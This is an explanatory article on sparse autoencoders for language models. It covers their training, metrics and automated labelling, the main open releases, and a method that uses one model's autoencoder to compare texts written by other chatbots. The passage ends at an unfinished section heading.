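# Open-source sparse autoencoders as interpreters of language model outputs: how far they can be reused and what they miss

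## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does it mean to reuse one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. For each piece of text the larger model processes, only a few of the SAE's many thousands of units are active. Many of these units respond to something a person can name, such as recipes, legal English or apologies. Training a good set of SAEs takes a lot of computation, but running one takes little, and several laboratories now publish trained SAEs for open models. Anyone can pass a text through an open model and its SAE to see which units are active, even if the text was written by a different model whose internals are secret.

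### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer adds its result to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), the paper accompanying a large set of SAEs from Google DeepMind, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. The vector at a chosen layer for a chosen token is called an activation. In Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, it has 2,304 numbers. An activation depends on the token and everything before it, so the word "bank" has different activations in a text about rivers and a text about loans.

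Interpreting an activation one number, or one neuron, at a time mostly fails. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Measuring along one direction then also picks up features in overlapping directions, but this interference stays small as long as few features are present at once.

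Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, notes that features with perfectly separate directions still produce them if those directions do not line up with the neurons. In both cases, the remedy is to look for directions instead of neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) proposed SAEs for that purpose at about the same time as Bricken and colleagues.

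### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer vector a, which has one entry for each unit, or latent:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder turns a back into an approximation of x:

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. The approximation x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of a few dictionary directions, plus a constant. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical width of 16,384 to 262,144 latents, with fewer than 1% active on any input.

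Training adjusts the SAE's weights to make a loss small, while the language model itself stays as it was:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(a)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises activations that use many latents, and the constant λ sets its weight. Neither term specifies which features the SAE should learn. Without the sparsity term, there would be little reason to expect the latents to mean anything, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can reconstruct almost any vector in infinitely many ways.

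A small made-up example illustrates both terms. Suppose a chatbot has written a recipe, and the activation at one token is x = (1.6, 1.3, 3.0). The SAE has five latents. To keep the arithmetic short, all offsets are zero, and the encoder measures x along each latent's direction by taking a dot product. The function σ keeps the two largest measurements and sets the rest to zero.

| Latent | Label | Direction | Measurement | Activation value |
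|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | numbers | (1, 0, 0) | 1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | apologies | (0, 1, 0) | 1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | cooking | (0, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | instructions | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | safety warnings | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 3.0 × (0, 0, 1) + 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 3.0). Subtracting it from x leaves an error of (0.4, −0.3, 0), which has a squared length of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 and is exactly 0.5 times the direction of latent 5. So if the model did build this activation out of cooking, instructions and a faint safety warning, the list of active latents includes the cooking and the instructions but not the warning, which is left in the reconstruction error.

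A perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents match what the model represents. Latents 3, 4 and 5 with values 3.0, 2.0 and 0.5 rebuild x perfectly, but so do latents 1, 2 and 3 with values 1.6, 1.3 and 3.0, which would mean that the token involves numbers and apologies but no warning. If the penalty is λ for each active latent, both perfect versions have a loss of 3λ, while the two-latent version has a loss of 0.25 + 2λ, which is lower when λ is above 0.25. The loss doesn't measure whether the latents are the features the model really uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, accordingly treats good reconstruction and the recovery of the true features as separate achievements that need separate tests.

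### Five ways to get sparsity

Published SAEs differ mainly in σ and in the penalty. The SAEs of Bricken and colleagues use ReLU, which replaces negative measurements with zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all activation values. This penalty grows with the strength of activations as well as their number, so the SAE tends to underestimate how strongly a feature is present. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest measurements at every token, as in the example above.

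A fixed k gives every token the same number of active latents, even though some tokens carry more information than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch instead, so that n tokens share n × k active latents. In the paper's tests, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the use of JumpReLU in SAEs, which gives each latent a learned threshold. A measurement below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it passes unchanged. The penalty then counts the active latents, whatever their size.

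The fifth variant, the Matryoshka SAE, changes how the dictionary is arranged and can be combined with the rules above. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first m₁ to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full width, adding up the squared errors of these reconstructions. The early latents must reconstruct the activation without the later ones, which pushes them towards general features, such as punctuation, and leaves specific ones, such as question marks, to later latents.

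A downloaded BatchTopK SAE no longer uses the batch rule it was trained with, because under that rule the latents of one text depend on which other texts are in the batch. After training, its makers replace the rule with a fixed threshold, which makes it a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) explains. The paper's main finding is that a badly chosen level of sparsity, meaning the number of active latents, gives incorrect features.

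### L0, unexplained variance and added loss

A released SAE usually comes with three numbers. One is L0, the average number of latents active on a token, which is 2 in the toy example.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's error with the error of a trivial guess, namely the average activation x̄:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

A value of zero means the reconstruction is perfect, and one means it is no better than the guess. If x̄ is zero in the toy example, its single token gives 0.25 ÷ 13.25, or about 1.9%.

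A low FVU can mislead when one direction is much larger than the others. If the third number of the toy activation were 30 instead of 3, the error would still be 0.25 and the SAE would still miss 5.9% of what lies in the other two dimensions, but the FVU would drop to 0.03%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows the same problem in real language models, many of which produce extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. The paper's own SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The gap varies a lot among released SAEs. In Gemma Scope, the error outside the dominant direction is only a few percent larger than the reported FVU, and in its successor, Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice as large. In Qwen Scope it is close to 100 times as large, but only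 about 1.03 times as large when the extreme activations are left out, as the SAE's makers did in training.

The third number is the added loss, which is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the activation x at the SAE's layer and the remaining layers run as usual. It weighs reconstruction errors by their effect on the model's predictions instead of by their size. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly equal FVU at different places inside a layer but a higher added loss in the residual stream, probably because everything downstream depends on it. They computed most of their figures on text of the same kind as the training text, so those figures do not show how well an SAE handles other kinds of text.

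### How a latent gets its label

Training produces tens of thousands of numbered latents without names, too many for people to name by hand, so another language model names them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the host model (the model whose activations the SAE was trained on) and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they then showed Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and had it write a short description of what the excerpts share. One latent was active on "return", "circle back", "retreat" and "regression", and received a label about words for movement or change, often back to an earlier state.

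In the last step, a language model tests the label by using it to sort new excerpts into those that activate the latent and those that do not. Labels that do not help with the sorting get a low score. Producing the labels costs about $200 per million latents.

Non-activating examples can also be used earlier, when the label is written. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that gives the labelling model 10 random phrases that activate the latent and 10 that do not, and prompts it to name the property that only the activating ones have. For example, if the activating phrases all come from recipes in polite English, comparing them with other polite English text points to cooking as the property, rather than language or tone.

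The choice of examples affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest activations gives specific labels that miss the weaker cases, while examples spread evenly over all strengths can give labels too vague to be useful. Excerpts of 32 tokens are also too short to show features that only appear over longer stretches of text. Some latents are rarely active in the sample, and in one SAE with 131,000 latents, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, by the company Goodfire, describes a further problem with chat models. Many of the most influential latents are active on punctuation or on the special tokens that separate turns of a conversation, and the labelling model tends to describe the token rather than the information about the context that the latent carries. A label is a guess from examples,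 with no known correct answer to check it against.

### Three kinds of reuse

Once an SAE and its labels exist, "reusing" them can mean three different things, and they support different conclusions.

The simplest way to reuse an SAE is to run new text through the host model and apply the SAE to the resulting activations. The text may be a news article or something the host wrote itself. An activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so running a finished conversation through the host again, with the same prompt and formatting, reproduces the activations from when the host was generating it, apart from rounding. The active latents then describe the internal states that led to the host's next words. Running only the answer through the host, without the prompt, does not reproduce those activations.

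One can also use the host model to read text that a different model wrote. Jiang and colleagues call a host in this role a "reader" model, and they used Llama 3.3 70B with a Goodfire SAE to compare answers from models such as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reader model receives only the text, splits it into its own tokens and computes its own activations, which the SAE processes exactly as it did in training. The method therefore works even on models whose internals outsiders can't access. However, the latents describe the text as Llama represents it, so they can't reveal any internal state of Grok-4 that left no trace in its wording.

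Finally, one can feed a different model's activations directly into the SAE, even though it was never trained on them. This is most plausible for a base model and the chat model that its developers trained from it, because the chat model starts from the base model's weights and may still use similar directions. Unrelated models learn their directions separately, even when their activation vectors have the same length. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B both have activations of 3,584 numbers, so an SAE for one will run on the other without an error message, but a latent labeled "cooking" would respond to whatever the other model represents in that direction. To reuse the SAE in such a case, one would first have to train a translation from one model's activations to the other's.

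## Which sparse autoencoders can be downloaded, and how do they differ?

Each SAE fits one place in one model, so choosing an SAE also means choosing a model. Four organisations have published large sets. Google DeepMind made Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to Gemma 3. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), from Fudan University in Shanghai, covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire released one SAE for each of two Llama chat models in January 2025 (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, covers seven models. Smaller groups and individuals have since added SAEs for newer models.

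### The main releases

| Release | Host models | Base or chat | Layers | Width | L0 | Architecture | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | Base, plus a few SAEs for the 9B chat model | All for 2B and 9B, three for 27B | 16K to 1M | Several versions of each SAE | JumpReLU | Google's pretraining text (base hosts) |
| Llama Scope, October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Base | All 32 | 32K, 128K | About 50 | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | SlimPajama, a public mix of web text, code and books |
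| Goodfire, January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Chat | 19 (8B), 50 (70B) | 64K (70B) | 91 (8B), 121 (70B) | Based on an Anthropic recipe from April 2024 | LMSYS-Chat-1M, public chatbot conversations |
| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Both | All | 16K and 256K, plus 64K and 1M at four layers | 10 to 150 | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training | Google's pretraining text, then chats for the chat hosts |
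| Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B | Base, except Qwen3.5-27B | All | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 | TopK | Alibaba's in-house pretraining data |

In latent counts, K means 1,024 and M means about a million. In model names, 8B means 8 billion parameters, and A3B means the model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

The makers' totals are hard to compare. Lieberum and colleagues count more than 400 SAEs in Gemma Scope, or more than 2,000 if versions with different L0 count separately. The 256 in Llama Scope come from 32 layers, four places in each layer and two widths. At one of the four places, the network is a transcoder, which predicts the output of one component of the layer from its input instead of rebuilding an activation. Only 64 of the 256 are SAEs for the residual stream. Qwen-Scope has 544 SAEs, all for the residual stream,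 in 14 groups that each contain one SAE for every layer of a model.

Goodfire's two SAEs offer no choice of layer, which may matter for reading texts. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that, in the company's experience, steering (changing a model's output by adding or removing a direction) works best with narrow, sparse SAEs near the middle of the model. It adds that recognising properties of a text probably works better with wider SAEs at early or late layers.

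The releases also differ in how much they use chat models and conversations. Most hosts in Qwen-Scope are base models, which have had no separate training in conversation. Qwen3.5-27B is the exception, but its SAEs also learned from pretraining data rather than chats. Goodfire used chat models as hosts and trained its SAEs only on conversations. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs for the base versions of Gemma 3 on pretraining text, then continued training copies of them for the chat versions on conversations. These conversations paired users' prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and another public collection with answers from the Gemma chat models.

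An SAE can only learn features that occur in its training text, so it helps to know what that text was. Of the five releases, only Llama Scope and Goodfire's SAEs were trained entirely on datasets that outsiders can inspect.

### What the training cost

In Gemma Scope, the narrowest SAEs were trained on activations from 4 billion tokens, the widest on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion. An activation at one place in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers of 4 bytes each, so storing the activations for 8 billion tokens takes about 100 tebibytes of disk. Lieberum and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, which processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day.

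A full set takes a lot of computation and storage because this has to be repeated for every layer of several models. Gemma Scope used more than 20% of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Lieberum and colleagues kept the activations because they wanted to train many SAEs on the same ones, and storing them for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much, and trained more than a trillion SAE parameters.

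Few outsiders can spend that much, so they either reuse these SAEs or train on less text. David Chanin, who develops SAE software, trained the SAEs in *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* on 750 million tokens, less than a fifth of what the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on. Starting from an existing SAE also reduces the training needed. *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, a community release from June 2026, contains Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 4 E4B after further training for the chat version. The resulting SAEs explain about 80% of the variance on ordinary English text, with an L0 near 100.

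### Independent releases

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of open models, lists many of the smaller releases. It also covers other interpretability tools, so a listed model may not have an SAE.

Several of the listed SAEs are by Chanin, and they usually cover only a few layers of a model. Decode Research's *Olmo-3 SAEs for use with the SAELens library* offers SAEs for layers 4, 16 and 28 of Allen AI's Olmo 3 7B. They combine BatchTopK with Matryoshka training and have an L0 of 100. Similar SAEs followed for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 in May 2026 (Neuronpedia, *Qwen3.5-0.8B*) and for Google's Gemma 4 in June. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* provides about 131,000 latents at layer 30 of the 31B version.

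Other releases cover reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The Fudan group trained SAEs with 32K latents on a Llama 8B model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1, and Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope R1* lets readers browse them. EleutherAI's *Sparse Autoencoders* includes an SAE for a smaller, Qwen-based imitation of R1. Goodfire released one for layer 37 of R1 itself in April 2025. In July 2026, dams2005, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, released *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B. The researcher Andy Arditi has released BatchTopK SAEs for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

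Documentation varies a lot. *REINS SAE*, released in August 2026 for the base versions of Qwen3.5 2B and 4B, reports average reconstruction errors of 9.5% and 11%, with fewer than 1% of latents dead (never active). It warns that these numbers do not establish what any single latent means. The largest independent set of SAEs for Gemma 4 is on a personal website, where Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* offers TopK SAEs for all 60 layers of the 31B model, with 43,008 latents each.

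In November 2026, Goodfire released an atlas of individual neurons rather than an SAE. The accompanying paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), argues that individual neurons are easier to describe than researchers had believed.

### From the download to a list of features

A downloaded SAE consists of the encoder and decoder matrices, the offsets and, for JumpReLU, the thresholds. A configuration file usually lists the layer, the width and the L0. The narrowest SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 latents for activations of 2,304 numbers, so its two matrices contain about 75 million weights, or 300 megabytes at 4 bytes each. The host model is a separate, much larger download, and the labels are usually stored elsewhere too.

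Each layer has several SAEs, so the user has to pick one. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* download page for the Gemma 3 4B chat model recommends 64K or 256K latents and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks.

SAELens, a free software library, loads SAEs from many releases in the same way. The user names a release and an SAE, runs a text through the host model, and passes the activations from the SAE's layer to the library's encode function. The result is a table with one row per token and one column per latent. For example, the SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B in SAELens' *qwen3.5-27b* release have 81,920 latents and keep at most 100 per token. A 500-token chatbot answer therefore produces a table with about 41 million entries, of which at most 50,000 are nonzero.

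SAELens accepts any activations of the right length, so a mix-up of two layers can go unnoticed. Users also need to leave out the tokens that the makers left out in training. Lieberum et al. and He et al. both skipped the markers for the beginning and end of a text. The Qwen team left out extreme activations, which are most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token.

Neuronpedia offers much of this without any programming. According to Neuronpedia, it and SAELens both belong to Decode Research. Each latent has a page, or dashboard, showing its label if it has one, the excerpts on which it was most active, how often it is active, and the tokens it makes the host more likely to write next. Visitors can search the labels of more than 50 million latents and other directions. For many SAEs, they can also enter text and see which latents respond. Programs can send the same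 requests through an API, and anyone can download the labels in bulk.

Neuronpedia's website is less suited to long texts. Its late-2025 update, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, announced support for Goodfire's largest SAE with a limit of four texts per request and 256 tokens per text. Visitors also can't run their own text through Chanin's SAE for Gemma 4 31B, though they can browse its latents.

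### Missing labels and removed features

Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B has 65,536 latents, but Jiang and colleagues found existing labels for only 61,521 of them, leaving 4,015 (6%) unlabelled. Goodfire originally offered the labels through its own software rather than with the download, and retired that service in February 2026. By then Neuronpedia had generated its own labels for the same SAE, so users still have labels, though not the ones Jiang and colleagues used.

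Some newer releases have much larger gaps in their labels. Kruger had Claude and GPT-4o each label 50 latents per layer, for a total of 3,000 out of about 2.6 million. On Neuronpedia, at least one latent from Chanin's Gemma 4 SAE has a dashboard but no label. Anyone who wants to use such a latent has to name it from examples. These dashboards are based on a small sample of the Pile, a public text collection. The sample contains 16,384 excerpts of 128 tokens each, or about 2 million tokens.

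Labels can also change while the SAE stays the same. In its late 2025 update, Neuronpedia replaced many Gemma Scope labels with ones from a new labelling method. The same latent may therefore have different labels in studies done before and after the update.

Goodfire deliberately removed harmful latents from its SAEs but does not report how many. In total, it removed about 30% of the latents from its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% from its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, including dead latents. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which occur in parts of LMSYS-Chat-1M. A separate Goodfire safety statement also mentions explicit material and malicious behaviour.

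The percentages come from Goodfire's description of its hosted service, but the company also removed toxic features from the 70B download, according to the download page. If it removed the same share, about 2,300 latents are missing, which could explain only slightly more than half of the missing labels. Safety researchers can ask Goodfire for the removed features. Other users who check chatbot answers with these SAEs could miss violent or criminal content, because the latents that would have responded to it may have been removed.

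### Closed models

Outsiders cannot run SAEs on the leading closed models, though the developers have trained some for their own research. He et al. list SAEs with up to 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and up to 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Outsiders could not use these SAEs even if their weights were published, because customers of a closed model receive only its text, not its activations.

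The same limit applies to natural language autoencoders, a newer tool from Anthropic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe an activation in sentences instead of as a list of latents. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, but the trained versions it published are for open models.

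## How is one model's SAE used to read what another model wrote?

In December 2025, Jiang and colleagues built a procedure for comparing texts from any source, using Llama 3.3 70B and its Goodfire SAE to read them. They used it to compare ten recent chatbots, half of them closed, and to search training data for odd patterns. The procedure is mostly counting, after which a second language model, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, describes the results in words and checks them.

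### From a text to a list of properties

Each document, such as one chatbot answer, goes through the reader model and its SAE separately. Of each latent's activation values, one per token, the procedure keeps only the highest. If a_i(d, t) is the activation of latent i at token t of document d, then

v_i(d) = max over t of a_i(d, t)

A document of any length becomes a list of 65,536 numbers, which Jiang and colleagues call an SAE embedding. Search software already uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. A single number in an ordinary embedding has no meaning of its own, but each number in an SAE embedding belongs to one latent, and most latents have a label.

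For many purposes it is enough to know whether a latent was active at all. The next step therefore binarises the list:

b_i(d) = 1 if v_i(d) > 0, and 0 otherwise

The document now has a yes or no for every label, such as yes for "cooking", yes for "numbered lists" and no for "apologies". These values depend only on the document, so the results of one pass through the reader model can be reused in every later comparison. The interface to the SAE accepted at most 2,048 tokens, and Jiang and colleagues analysed only texts shorter than that.

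In this version, the reader model processes the answer without the prompt. An answer such as "twice a day, with food" could be about vitamins or a dog's medicine, and the activations would be the same in both cases. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) instead give the reader model both the prompt and the answer, but take the maximum over the answer's tokens only.

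### Counting differences between two sets of texts

Dataset diffing means finding the properties that are more frequent in one set of texts than in another. The frequency of latent i in a set A is the share of documents in which it is active at least once:

f_i(A) = (number of documents in A with b_i = 1) ÷ (number of documents in A)

The frequency difference between sets A and B is then

Δ_i = f_i(A) − f_i(B)

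The following counts are invented. Two chatbots, A and B, have each answered the same 1,000 prompts.

| Label of the latent | Active in A's answers | Active in B's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| offers of further help | 620 | 180 | +0.44 |
| colons before lists | 910 | 850 | +0.06 |
| apologies | 90 | 70 | +0.02 |
| French text | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Sorting by the last column puts the offers of help on top. The comparison covers every latent in the SAE's dictionary, so you can find this difference between the two chatbots without suspecting it beforehand.

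To find what is distinctive about one model among many, the procedure subtracts the highest frequency that any of the others reaches:

Δ_i = f_i(target) − max over k of f_i(D_k)

Here D_1, D_2 and so on are the other models' answers. If a third invented chatbot offers further help in 500 of its 1,000 answers, A's difference falls from 0.44 to 0.12.

### From latents to checked hypotheses

A sorted list of latents is still hard to use because labels can be wrong and many latents respond to nearly the same thing. Jiang and colleagues keep up to 200 latents with the largest differences, leaving out any with a difference below 0.03. In the invented example, this removes the apologies. Gemini then writes a new label for each remaining latent. The new labels can be more specific because they are based on the texts being compared, while the original labels were based on examples in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

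Gemini then receives all the new descriptions, with an example for and against each one, and is asked, "What are the most significant, interesting differences?" It is instructed to ignore any latent whose description does not fit the marked tokens and to merge the rest into at most ten distinct hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a sentence that could be true or false of a single answer, such as "This response makes a polite, open offer of continued help."

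The last step does not use the SAE. An LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a text has a stated property, reads each answer alongside the hypothesis and replies yes or no. If it is unsure, it must reply no. Suppose the judge finds offers of help in 540 of A's answers and 150 of B's. The published difference would be 39 percentage points, even though the difference in how often the latent was active was 44 points. The check matters because a latent can be active on texts that lack the property in its label and inactive on texts that have it.

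Jiang and colleagues count a hypothesis as valid if the judged difference is above one percentage point. This is a low bar, because with 1,000 independent answers per model and a property that occurs in about half of them, chance alone produces a typical error of about 2.2 points. The judge also reads the same answers that suggested the hypothesis, which favours differences that are partly accidental. Kempf and colleagues use 500 new prompts for this check. They also point out that a difference in frequency depends on both how common a property is and how well it separates the models. A property found in 10% of one model's answers and none of the other's has the same 10-point difference as a property found in 55% and 45%, but only the first property's presence in an answer identifies the model with certainty.

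### What the maximum discards

Taking the maximum over tokens discards the order of events in a text and how often each one occurs. An answer that refuses and then helps has the same list of active latents as one that helps and then refuses, if the same latents are active at some point in both. An answer with one apology in its opening line and an answer with an apology in every paragraph both get a 1 for apology.

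The length of a text influences most entries in the binarised list, even though the list does not record it, because a longer text gives every latent more chances to be active. If a latent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being active on any given token, whatever the text is about, it will be active somewhere in about 7% of 68-token answers and about 39% of 496-token answers. A comparison of a terse model with a wordy one could therefore show large differences in latents that have nothing to do with how the models behave.

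Those two lengths come from Kempf and colleagues' comparison of Qwen-2.5-7B before and after training on risky financial advice, which shortened its average answer from 495.8 to 68.1 tokens. The shortening did not appear in the results of their SAE method. Using the judge does not fully solve the problem either, since a long answer also has more room for a disclaimer or an offer of help.

### Properties that occur together

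The same yes-or-no lists can show which properties tend to appear in the same document. This is useful for finding biases and accidents in training data, such as a collection in which all the French texts happen to contain emojis. Jiang and colleagues measure the association with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If P(i) is the share of documents in which latent i is active, and P(i, j) the share in which both i and j are, then

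NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) ÷ (P(i) P(j))] ÷ (−log P(i, j))

The fraction inside the first logarithm compares how often the two latents occur together with how often they would by chance. Dividing by −log P(i, j) keeps the result between −1 and 1. A value of 0 means the latents are independent, and 1 means each occurs only with the other.

In another example with invented counts, a latent for French is active in 50 of 1,000 documents, a latent for emojis in 40, and both in 32. If the two were independent, we would expect both to be active in 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 2 documents, so they coincide 16 times as often as expected. The NPMI is log 16 ÷ (−log 0.032) = 2.77 ÷ 3.44, or about 0.81.

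Jiang and colleagues preferred NPMI to a simpler measure, the share of documents with one latent that also have the other, because NPMI stays low when two latents coincide mostly because both are common. For the emojis, the share is 32 ÷ 40, or 80%. Suppose two very common latents, for commas and for the word "the", are each active in 800 documents and coincide in 700. Their share is higher, at 87.5%, but chance alone would give 640 coincidences, and their NPMI is only 0.25.

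With 65,536 latents there are more than two billion pairs, and most of the strong associations are trivial, such as "dog" with "pet". The procedure therefore selects pairs with a high NPMI but dissimilar labels, comparing the labels by their ordinary embeddings. A language model also removes latents about grammar or formatting. Another filter drops pairs whose latents mostly activate on the same or neighbouring tokens, since both latents may represent the same thing. A person still has to read the remaining pairs and decide which are worth pursuing.

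To test this, Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts among 990 from the Pile. One kind was Croatian text full of emojis, another explained baseball rules in slang, and a third expressed conservative economic opinions in academic prose. The method recovered the planted combinations. In 5,000 internet comments, it found that latents for offensive language coincide with latents for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, it linked question-and-answer formats with software, and biographies with lists of categories. The Pile contains many pages from the programming forum Stack Exchange, which explains the first pair, and from Wikipedia, which explains the second.

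### Grouping and searching by label

Because the latents have labels, a user can keep only the ones that concern a chosen aspect of a text. Jiang and colleagues use this for targeted clustering, which groups documents by an aspect such as tone or style of reasoning. The user supplies a phrase, and the procedure keeps the latents whose labels are most similar to it. It then groups documents by their Jaccard similarity. For each pair of documents, this is the number of kept latents active in both divided by the number active in at least one.

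Suppose one maths solution is about the price of shirts and another is about train times, but both set out their steps with "first" and "then". In this invented example, they share 60 of their 300 active latents, a similarity of 0.2, but 15 of their 20 active latents about reasoning, a similarity of 0.75. Keeping only the reasoning latents makes the solutions look more similar despite their different subjects.

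Jiang and colleagues also used the method to group 1,000 real solutions to school maths problems. They kept the 500 latents with labels closest to "step by step reasoning" and got three groups. Solutions in one group used words like "first" and "then", those in another connected their steps with "so" and "since", and those in the third consisted mainly of direct calculations. As a check, a language model sorted the solutions again using only descriptions of the groups. It put 75%, 55% and 73% of them back in their original groups, compared with about a third expected from guessing. Ordinary embeddings grouped the same solutions by subject, such as money or time.

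Jiang and colleagues found no combination of phrases and number of latents that made clustering reproduce the sentiment or emotion categories people had already given to tweets. A likely reason is that every latent counts equally in the similarity measure. If an SAE has many latents for kinds of sadness and few for surprise, clustering will separate kinds of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise.

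Retrieval, or searching a collection, also starts with the labels. The procedure finds latents whose labels are similar to the query, and a language model can remove irrelevant ones and rank the rest. Each document's score is a weighted sum of its values v_i(d) for these latents, with most of the weight on the highest-ranked ones. Putting almost all the weight on the top latent worked poorly, because labels are usually narrower than the query and sometimes wrong.

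This kind of search is most useful for properties that a text has but does not mention. For the query about answers stuck in a repetitive loop, the three best latents all had labels about a model repeating itself, and the top result was a French text that kept returning to the words "de la peur". A search with an ordinary embedding returned texts about models and memory problems, none of which were stuck in a loop. Neither clustering nor retrieval selects a latent whose label is missing or misleading, even if that latent would have worked well.

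### Tests with known answers

Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure on known differences before looking for unknown ones. In one test, they compared film descriptions in each genre with 500 from other genres. In the other, they used chatbot answers to the same questions in more than a dozen tones, such as casual, sarcastic or imaginative. GPT-5 compared the labels of the top five latents with the true genre or tone and gave 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise.

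The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. For action films, a top latent's label about action plots and dramatic confrontations got full marks. For romance, a label about "will they/won't they" tropes got 0.5, and for musicals, a label about developing a creative scenario got 0.

One good label among the five could be enough for a high score, because GPT-5 was told to use the closest match when there were several candidates. The averages therefore don't show that three quarters of the latents were right. Some scores are also too low. For the "organized" tone, the top latent responded to transitions between questions and answers in educational texts and scored 0.5. The instruction behind that tone was to structure the answer as a list of frequently asked questions, so the latent matched the actual change in the text more precisely than the word "organized" did.

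Smaller readers from the Gemma 2 family recovered fewer of the known differences.

### Grok-4 and nine other models

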